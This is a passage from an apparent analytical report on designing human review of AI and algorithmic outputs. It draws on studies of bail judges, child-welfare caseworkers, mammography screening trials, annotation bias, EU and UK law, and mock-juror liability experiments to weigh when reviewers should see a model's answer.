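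Eiermann and colleagues help to explain such results with transcripts of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports. For some reports, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. A high score changed their decision only twice. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on the family's history and lacked context.

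This criticism was often fair, since about two thirds of children with even the top score would not enter out-of-home care. But the caseworkers also tended to discount scores that differed from their own assessment, and a score can't correct people's mistakes if they accept it only when they already agree with it. Transcripts can show how people talk about a score, but not what they would have decided without it.

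Lee and colleagues measured a score's influence without assuming that there is a right decision. They define "algorithmic sensitivity" as:

sensitivity = E[Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)]

Here Y is 1 if the official makes the favourable decision and 0 if not, and E is the average over the same people. The researchers built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university, and the models scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

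Lee and colleagues conclude that which score appeared largely didn't affect decisions. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of that rate. When the scores disagreed, they usually differed by only one or two points. Low sensitivity to the score also doesn't prove good judgment, because an official who never looks at the score has a sensitivity of zero.

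All these tools produce scores or fixed recommendations. A language model that summarises a file or drafts the decision could also influence which facts an official notices, so the modest effects in these studies may not apply to it.

### Consistency and prejudice

The best argument for showing the score early is that officials differ too much in how they decide. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that decisions lose legitimacy when they depend on which official gets the case. A score gives every official the same starting point, and it appears before they have settled on a prejudiced first impression. Asking officials for their reasons first could make the problem worse by committing them to that impression.

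Many officials also seem to overrate their own judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) estimates that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study measures accuracy, so a judge who knowingly accepted more risk to keep a family together could score poorly. But most judges who say they override the tool because they can tell who is dangerous seem to be wrong.

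Haim and Vaithianathan describe a randomized trial in child welfare by Grimon and Mills, in which a risk-scoring tool made interventions more accurate, reduced hospital-reported child injuries, and narrowed racial and economic disparities.

However, a shared score doesn't make officials consistent if they follow it to different degrees. Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool influenced some of Virginia's judges more than others. They found no statewide effect on racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

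Such selective overrides can create a disparity even when a tool helps both groups. Suppose judges release 50 of every 100 black defendants and 50 of every 100 white defendants with a certain score. The court then introduces a recommendation to release them all. If judges override it for 35 of the black defendants and 20 of the white ones, they release 65 and 80. More people in both groups are released than before, but there is now a gap of 15 points between people with the same score. Lee and colleagues report that Albright found a pattern of this kind in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites other studies with similar findings.

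Discretion can also reduce a disparity. Lee and colleagues summarise research by Cheng and others, who found that the gap between the rates at which black and white children's cases went forward was 9% when caseworkers used their judgment and 20% for the algorithm alone. The 20% is what the gap would have been if everyone had followed the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show what caseworkers would have done without a score.

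None of these field studies tested when to show the score. The closest evidence is Green and Chen's 2019 experiment with laypeople, in which recording a prediction before seeing the score was associated with a smaller racial disparity. The reasons-first screen is worth trying for judges and caseworkers, but a court should test it before adopting it everywhere.

### Designing for departures

The screen should state what the model did not consider. The tool that Haim and Vaithianathan studied doesn't use the facts of the current report, although the law requires caseworkers to decide based on those facts. A line such as "This score uses the family's past records, not today's report" would show caseworkers which part of the assessment is left to them. If the screen shows a recommendation, it should also show the threshold used and who chose it.

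Departing from the recommendation should be no harder than agreeing with it, so the screen should start with no option selected and require the same number of steps for each. If agreeing takes one click and departing takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a tired official has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the case. An agency that wants a supervisor to check some decisions can choose them by what is at stake, such as the removal of a child from home, whether or not the official agreed with the tool.

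Officials should also give reasons whether they follow the recommendation or depart from it. Asking for a reason only when they depart treats the recommendation as correct by default and leaves no record of whether those who agreed had thought about the case. Asking every time may produce stock phrases, so a busy agency could ask for a full explanation in a random sample of cases and one sentence in the rest.

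Reading judges' reasons one at a time won't reveal selective overrides, because each reason may sound sensible. A judge might cite "unstable housing" for a black defendant and overlook it for a white one a week later. The court needs to compare overrides by group among defendants with similar scores and charges, counting harsher and more lenient overrides separately. If judges make harsher overrides for 10% of white defendants and 15% of black defendants, the court needs about 700 cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few judges will have that many, so the court should usually look for the pattern across all its judges. A gap is a reason to read the files, but it doesn't prove prejudice, since the cases may differ in ways the score misses. The absence of a gap doesn't prove fairness either, because the criminal records behind the score may partly reflect whom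 the police chose to stop.

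## Reviewers who serve as an independent check

Some organisations have people review a model's output mainly to catch its mistakes. They want a second judgment whose errors are not copied from the first. A reviewer can provide this only if she is often right when the model is wrong, so it matters which cases she gets wrong as well as how many.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right on 80%. If she starts copying the model, her accuracy rises to 90%, which would count as an improvement in most of the experiments described so far. But she now catches none of the model's mistakes, and the organisation could get the same decisions without her.

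The case for hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own is strongest when she serves as an independent check, because a checker who has seen the answer may only be repeating it. A radiologist chosen for her expertise, by contrast, may decide better after seeing it. If the interface lets a checker revise her judgment after seeing the model's answer, the organisation should also keep her original judgment, because only that one is independent.

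### Errors that coincide

Suppose the cases have yes-or-no answers, the model errs in 10% of them and the reviewer errs in 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, their answers match in those cases and nobody notices the error. They are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in the remaining 26%, which go to adjudication.

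Errors are rarely independent, because a blurry image is hard for people and models alike. If a is the model's error rate, b is the reviewer's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both wrong = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)]

disagreement = a + b − 2 × (both wrong)

Here the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 3.6 percentage points, and the model and reviewer are both wrong in 5.6% of cases. If the reviewer instead sees the model's answer from the start and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 60% of the 10%, or 6% of all cases, pass with an error.

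| | Model errors that pass | Cases sent to adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden, independent errors | 2% | 26% |
| Answer hidden, error correlation of 0.3 | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Answer shown, 60% of wrong answers accepted | 6% | Depends on how many right answers she rejects |

Hiding the model's answer stops a reviewer from copying it, but she may still make the same mistakes because she finds the same cases hard. If her errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the model's, she is wrong on 56% of the cases the model gets wrong and only 16% of the others, even though she has never seen its answers. Hiding the answer then prevents just 0.4 percentage points of error, compared with 4 if her errors were independent of the model's. An organisation can test for this by having people judge some of the model's known errors without seeing its answers. If they make most of the same mistakes, reviewers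 need different evidence, such as another scan or the original documents, more than a different interface.

Shared errors also make the process look better than it is. If the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the model's rises from 0 to 0.3, the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from 2.7% to 6.9%. But disagreements fall from 26% to 18.8%, which a manager may mistake for improvement in the reviewer and the model. To check for shared errors, a panel of specialists could re-examine a random sample of agreed cases. In a sample of 200, they should find about 5 errors if errors are independent and about 14 if the correlation is 0.3.

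Even a small correlation between errors matters. In the face-matching experiment that showed advice only on disagreement, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.12, which was enough to more than double the number of shared mistakes.

### Sending disagreements to another person

Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to test a design called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. In the example above, a second reviewer who is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get 5.2% of all cases wrong. The first reviewer and the model would both be wrong in another 2%, so the total error rate would be 7.2%, compared with 10% for the model alone.

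The ten datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that include spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but pooling gives more weight to larger datasets, and over half the cases come from the rearrest study, where the gain was 5.8 points. The simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

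The gain came entirely from cases where the model was right. In those cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice, because the second person sided with the model in 71% of disagreements, compared with the 34% reported earlier for people with advice. When the model was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice. The second person rejected the model's answer in 47% of those disagreements, compared with 80% for people with advice. By the break-even rule used earlier for reviewer-first designs, the tree should do better than advice when the model is right more than about 53% of the time, and the model was right 77% of the time across these datasets.

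The tree produced better decisions overall but let through more of the model's mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who wants a check on the model. A case that misleads the model often misleads the second person too. The advised people were reluctant to change their answers, which helped when they had been right. An organisation that mainly wants to catch the model's errors shouldn't settle disagreements by asking another ordinary reviewer to vote. It could use a further test, such as a biopsy, or a more skilled adjudicator.

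Skill made a large difference in these data. Berger and colleagues sorted people in five of the datasets by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree did 5.6 to 17 points better than advice, depending on the first person's accuracy. With one from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. The tree also did worse in 3 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation or a statement of the model's accuracy. All three involved the fake hotel reviews, where the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so the tie-breakers were practically guessing.

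The design needs a tie-breaker in about a third of cases on average, ranging from 20% for experts viewing colonoscopy videos to 49% for the hotel reviews. The tree therefore uses about 1.34 people per case, while advice uses one. A hospital choosing between the two can decide whether the gain is worth the extra person. But the comparison is weak evidence that independence is better than advice, because a second person might have improved the advised decisions too. A fairer test would give both designs the same staffing, for example by sending a case to a second advised person whenever the first rejects the model's answer. Berger and colleagues did not test this.

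They also simulated the tree by pairing people from existing experiments, so nobody served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would probably know the case was disputed and might take more care. The first reviewer might take less care, knowing that someone else will look if she and the model disagree.

A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with a majority vote of three people who had no AI. This comparison favours the tree less on staffing. In six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and cost 28–44% less. One reason is that people's decisions tend to correlate more with other people's than with a model's, so a model can be a more independent check on a person than a colleague can. But the paper shows mathematically that when all these correlations are high, the tree can't do better than both the vote and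 the model alone.

### Second readers in breast screening

European breast-screening programmes used independent checks long before they used AI. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and in many programmes a third person or a meeting settles disagreements. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 mammograms for which neither reader knew the other's decision. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second readers' recalls added 82, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

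Breast screening programmes differ on whether the second reader should be blinded to the first reader's decision. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, blinded readers recall more women and find more cancers, but reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers look up the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that European guidance used to recommend blinding, but the latest version recommends it only for research.

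The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), added AI to double reading in Germany's national mammography screening programme. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software tagged examinations that it classified as clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and radiologists could see these tags before they read the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations to be unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

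Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

The effect of the visible "normal" tags is harder to assess. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tags may have made radiologists less careful, but the cancer counts are small, and both groups sent about 5% of such examinations to a consensus meeting.

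Overall, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing the tag. Before adjustment, recall was higher with AI (44.5 compared with 38.4), so the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment.

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with AI or standard double reading. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced the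 reading workload by 44%. This reduction implies that nearly nine in ten examinations in the AI group had only one human reader. In an interim analysis that Sánchez summarises, recall was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. Doctors therefore also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the rate in the MASAI trial was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This shows that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but does not establish that it was better.

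MASAI is evidence that blind reading isn't essential, because it used one human reader instead of two for most women and still found more cancers. A third study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the readings independent by not showing radiologists the software's result. An examination that the software scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. The detection rate with one radiologist and the software was 1.04 times the rate with two radiologists. MASAI's higher ratio of 1.29 doesn't show that its design is better, since the trials used different software and were designed to answer different questions. Neither trial compared showing radiologists the same software's result before their own reading with showing it afterward.

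### The order that regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes between second-reader and concurrent use of programs that mark suspicious areas on scans. In second-reader use, the doctor finishes her own interpretation before she sees the marks. In concurrent use, she can see them while she reads. The agency expects manufacturers to test a program under the use described in its labelling, so good results in one mode don't automatically support use in the other.

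The term "second reader" can mislead, because in breast screening it means another person with her own vote. In the FDA's sense, the same doctor makes both judgments, and only her first is independent of the software.

Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, searches digital images of prostate biopsies for signs of cancer. The pathologist must complete her initial review before she sees the software's result. If the software has found something suspicious, it then shows her the single spot most likely to be cancer so that she can look again. This design resembles PRAIM's alerts and suits a check whose main purpose is to catch missed cancers.

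The FDA's announcement described a study in which 16 pathologists examined 527 biopsy images. With the software, their detection of cancer improved by 7.3% on average, and their reading of benign images did not get worse. The study compared readings with and without the software, so it doesn't show that the required order caused the improvement. A hospital that cares about the order should make the image viewer enforce it, since a busy pathologist can ignore an instruction in the labelling.

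### Blind verification of fingerprints

An older example comes from forensic laboratories, where a colleague usually verifies a fingerprint examiner's conclusion that two prints come from the same person. In ordinary verification the colleague knows that conclusion, while in blind verification she receives clean copies of the prints without the first examiner's notes or conclusion.

One error shows why laboratories became interested in blind verification. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match before Spanish police identified someone else. The confirmations were not blind, but the US Justice Department's Inspector General (2006), in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, also blamed the unusual similarity of the two prints.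 A computer search of a huge database had found Mayfield's print because it looked so much like the one from Madrid. Blind verifiers could not have copied the first examiner's conclusion, but the similarity could still have misled them.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence about how often independent examiners share errors. In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second examination would have caught all of the false matches. It would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions, but not all, presumably because some prints were hard for everyone.

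If a laboratory verifies only matches, removing the first examiner's notes doesn't make verification blind, because the second examiner can infer the first conclusion from being given the case. To prevent this, the laboratory has to mix in pairs that the first examiner ruled out, or pairs it knows don't match. Reviewers of AI outputs have the same problem when they receive only the cases a model has flagged.

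### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

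"Separately" most naturally means that each person does her own verification, instead of both signing off on one. It doesn't clearly require either person to be blind to the other's conclusion. Even less clearly does it require them to be blind to the system's answer, since people must normally know what an identification is to "confirm" it. Recital 73, which explains the rule, supports this reading. Under the recital, the system's operator, who will usually have seen the match, may be one of the two people, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. A court might read "separately" more strictly, on the grounds that a second person who repeats the first adds no protection.

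The difference could be large. Suppose each person, working alone, would wrongly confirm 20% of the system's false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of them. With an error correlation of 0.3, both will confirm 8.8%. If the second person copies the first, both will confirm 20%. These figures may be optimistic, because a face search, like the fingerprint search that found Mayfield, tends to pick out people who look alike.

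An organisation may do more than the law requires. The screen could show each reviewer the camera image beside several similar faces, without the system's score or the other reviewer's answer, and ask which face matches, if any. Some sets should leave out the system's candidate, so that "none of these" is sometimes the right answer.

### Labels for measuring a model

Organisations also need independent judgments when they measure a model's accuracy. They compare its answers with reference labels, which are usually people's judgments of the same cases. Correcting the model's suggestions is quicker than labelling from scratch, but any error the labellers accept becomes a reference label. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and labellers accept 60% of its wrong answers, correct the rest and never reject a right one. The model's measured accuracy will be 96%, although its real accuracy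 is 90%.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with a control group that saw no suggestions. Members of the public labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The control group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81–87% among people who saw the suggestions.

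Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored an average of 0.47 against the labels people had made alone and 0.79 against the labels they had made with its suggestions. People applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when working alone and 19 when they saw the suggestions, so the suggestions would also have changed what a researcher concluded about the community.

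The unassisted labels aren't necessarily right. The task was subjective, the annotators weren't experts, and some suggestions may have included things they had missed. But testing a model against labels it helped produce can't show that the model is good. A second model isn't an obvious substitute for people either. GPT-4 and Llama, an open model from Meta, agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators (0.47 and 0.44), so they may well share errors.

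The design of the review form also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

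People caught 82% of mistyped figures but 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. The labels would therefore hide most errors of the second kind. The experiment can't show how much the suggestions distorted the labels, because everyone saw suggestions. But Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators is a poor sign of quality when they have all seen the same suggestions.

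Errors in the labels can also contaminate the model. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a model trained on labels from the same public collection. The model learns any systematic errors in those labels, and a student who copies its mistake is marked correct. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. Three readers who could see neither the labels nor the model's answers then graded the images again. They considered 23 too ambiguous to call, and on the other 27 the rise was from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

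This is only weak evidence that the original labels exaggerated the benefit. Dropping nearly half the images makes any effect harder to detect, and the new readers often disagreed with one another before discussing the cases. But the result does show that the estimated benefit of AI can depend on who provides the reference labels.

Showing reviewers the model's answer only after they have recorded their own is a reasonable compromise when a project needs both independent labels and the model's help. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, worked in this order. An expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement. The model had correctly identified some examples the annotators missed, which is a good reason to use it at this stage.

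Having an expert review only the cases where a person and the model disagree biases a yes-or-no test in the model's favour. When the expert changes the person's label, the new label is always the model's answer, so the model's score can only rise. Errors that the person and the model share stay in the answer key. The expert should therefore also review a random sample of the agreed cases, without knowing which answers came from the model.

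Having one unaided person label each case isn't enough either. With the error rates used earlier and independent errors, a model that is right 90% of the time would match that person's labels only 74% of the time, because the person's mistakes would count against the model. A better answer key needs several people to label each case without seeing the model's answers or one another's, and an adjudicator to decide the cases where they disagree.

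## Reviewers who bear legal responsibility

A radiologist who signs a report saying that a brain scan shows no bleeding is responsible for that conclusion, and she may have to defend it in court if the patient does have a bleed. This kind of review is meant to make a named person responsible for the decision, and it fails if that person had no real chance to judge or change what they signed.

A reviewer who is legally responsible for a decision needs to see everything she is signing for. Suppose software flags a scan as abnormal and the hospital stores the flag, but the reviewer's screen never shows it. She would be answering for a decision she made without a warning that her own hospital had. An independent checker can work without ever seeing the model's answer because someone else can compare the two judgments, but a reviewer who signs needs to see the answer herself. A screen that asks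 for her own judgment first may still suit her, but it has to show the model's answer before she signs so that she can look at the scan again.

She also needs time and the power to refuse. If the hospital gives her 200 scans in an eight-hour shift, she has 2.4 minutes for each, however good the screen is. She should be able to leave a case unsigned, pass it to a colleague or ask for another scan. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), people should be aware of their responsibility when they make a decision. A button labelled "Sign as responsible radiologist" makes her responsibility clearer than one labelled "Next".

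Finally, the reviewer needs a record of what she saw and when. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the model's flag appeared before or after she signed. The record should include the output itself, because an updated model may give a different answer for the same scan.

Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes how Virtual Radiologic, an American radiology company, compares the AI's output with a radiologist's report only after she has signed it. If they differ, a second radiologist examines the case and can return it to the original radiologist, who decides whether to amend her report. This avoids influencing her first reading and leaves the decision with the person who signed. But a treating doctor could act on the signed report before she corrects it, which matters for a stroke patient. It would be safer to save her provisional judgment, show her the AI's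 answer, and release the report only after she confirms or changes it.

### What EU and UK law requires of the screen

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. Paragraph 4 of the article lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood after amendments in July 2026.

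| What the overseer must be able to do | What a screen could provide | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Error rates for similar cases, and a warning about unusual inputs | How detailed this information must be |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reviewer-first stage, or just a written warning | Whether awareness has to change what she does |
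| Interpret the output correctly | The evidence behind it, and what a score of 80% means | Whether she sees it before or after judging the case |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | A way to do so in every case | Whether overriding may take more work than agreeing |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop control that works before harm occurs | How much warning she should get |

A provider could perhaps comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by showing the model's answer first, alongside a banner about automation bias, even if the banner changed nobody's behaviour. A screen that permanently hid the output would be harder to defend, because an overseer can't interpret or override something she never sees. Article 14 doesn't cover who is liable when oversight fails, which depends on other laws.

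The EU has postponed these obligations. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

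Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of online credit. There are exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A lender that wants to stay outside the rule needs a person to take a real part in the decision.

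In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered what "solely" means. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as one where the lender's reviewer looked only at the score. This description is a useful warning to designers, but the ruling classifies the agency's score and doesn't set a test for the lender's review interface.

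A loan officer who sees only a score and two buttons, "approve" and "decline", has little choice but to rely heavily on the score. She needs the application file and the authority to depart from the score. Under EU data protection guidelines from 2018, the reviewer should likewise have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

If the officer assesses the file before seeing the score, the lender has evidence that she considered more than the score. But if she then switches to "decline" whenever the score is low, the score still determines the decision. Neither Article 22 nor the judgment specifies how often a reviewer must depart from a score, and a careful officer may rarely depart from a reliable one. The rule may also change, since the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into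 force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act contains little other guidance on what "meaningful" means.

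The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, gives more practical detail on the *Human review* page of its audit guidance. The page says that reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI's decisions, as well as training and a manageable caseload. It warns that either automation bias or output that people can't interpret can make a review meaningless. It doesn't say when the reviewer should see the AI's answer, so showing it before or after she forms her own judgment could be acceptable if she has time to consider the result and can change it.

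### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overruled the AI

Courts have given designers little guidance on human review of AI outputs. Chiodo and colleagues knew of no EU or UK court case about a failed human review, and most American malpractice claims end in settlements. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases.

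Their first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, had more than 1,300 participants. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and another in which a radiologist missed a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

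In the second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that can worsen a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the jurors read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the flag. The rest read that she had examined it both before and after seeing the flag.

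The table shows how often jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed cases.

| Study | What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the flag | 75% (106 of 142) |
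| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the flag | 53% (74 of 140) |

The difference of about 22 points in the second study is too large to attribute to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 33 points). But the scenarios differed in both the order and the number of readings. Jurors may have valued the judgment the radiologist formed without the AI, or just that she looked twice. To separate these explanations, another group could read about a radiologist who examined the scan twice, both times after seeing the AI's flag. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, leaves the question open, suggesting that the benefit comes from reading twice, "or at least" from giving an interpretation before using the AI.

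The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, so Carey's suggestion that jurors were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp it can't be right. Perhaps jurors thought it was careless to reject a correct warning after one look, but felt that a radiologist who had looked twice had at least taken it seriously. But Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not investigate the reasons.

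Even with the second reading, more than half of jurors still found against the radiologist, about the same share as when there was no AI in the first study. So reading twice may have removed the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI, but not the blame for missing the bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Neither study tested what might be the worst case for the radiologist, in which she records a bleed, sees that the AI found nothing, and changes her correct answer.

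Real trials could also turn out differently. Xi and Shroff (2025) point out in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* that participants in the first study had fewer details than real jurors. Online participants who read a short case also don't hear expert witnesses or discuss the verdict with other jurors.

A hospital shouldn't choose an interface just because it is easier to defend in court, either. In both versions of the second study, the patient suffered the same injury. The veterinary radiologists who judged first rarely revised their answers, and a hospital whose staff did the same might become easier to defend without catching more bleeds. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading scans twice takes longer, and that each practice has to decide whether the lower legal risk is worth the extra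 time.

### The incentive to agree

Juries that are harsher on radiologists who contradict a correct AI give radiologists a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist studies a flagged scan and thinks there is only a 1% chance of a bleed. If she rejects the flag for 100 such patients, 99 can get the stroke drug without delay and one may suffer a terrible injury. If she accepts every flag, the 99 get the drug late or not at all. Rejecting the flags may well be better for these patients as a group, but the one mistake could lead to a lawsuit that the AI's correct answer makes harder for her to defend.

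Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the disagreement will count against them if they are wrong. He said patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, which everyone pays for. His account is plausible, but the juror studies didn't measure how radiologists behave. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The survey result doesn't prove that this fear changes their decisions, but Albright's research on Kentucky bail suggests that recommendations affect judges partly by shielding them from blame.

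Hiding the AI's answer until the radiologist has judged the scan doesn't remove this incentive, because she can still change her answer once she sees the flag. The hospital could instead have radiologists share the responsibility, for example by having a second one help decide whether to reject a flag for a dangerous condition.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rates may also help the radiologist. It did in the first study when the AI had also missed the bleed, and Bernstein says that jurors who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. But the effect probably depends on the rate. Rejecting a flag seems reasonable if half of all flags are false alarms, but if only one in 100 is, the patient's lawyer would want the jury to know. The radiologist should see the relevant rate while she is deciding, because a figure first presented at trial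 couldn't have informed her judgment.

### Blame without control

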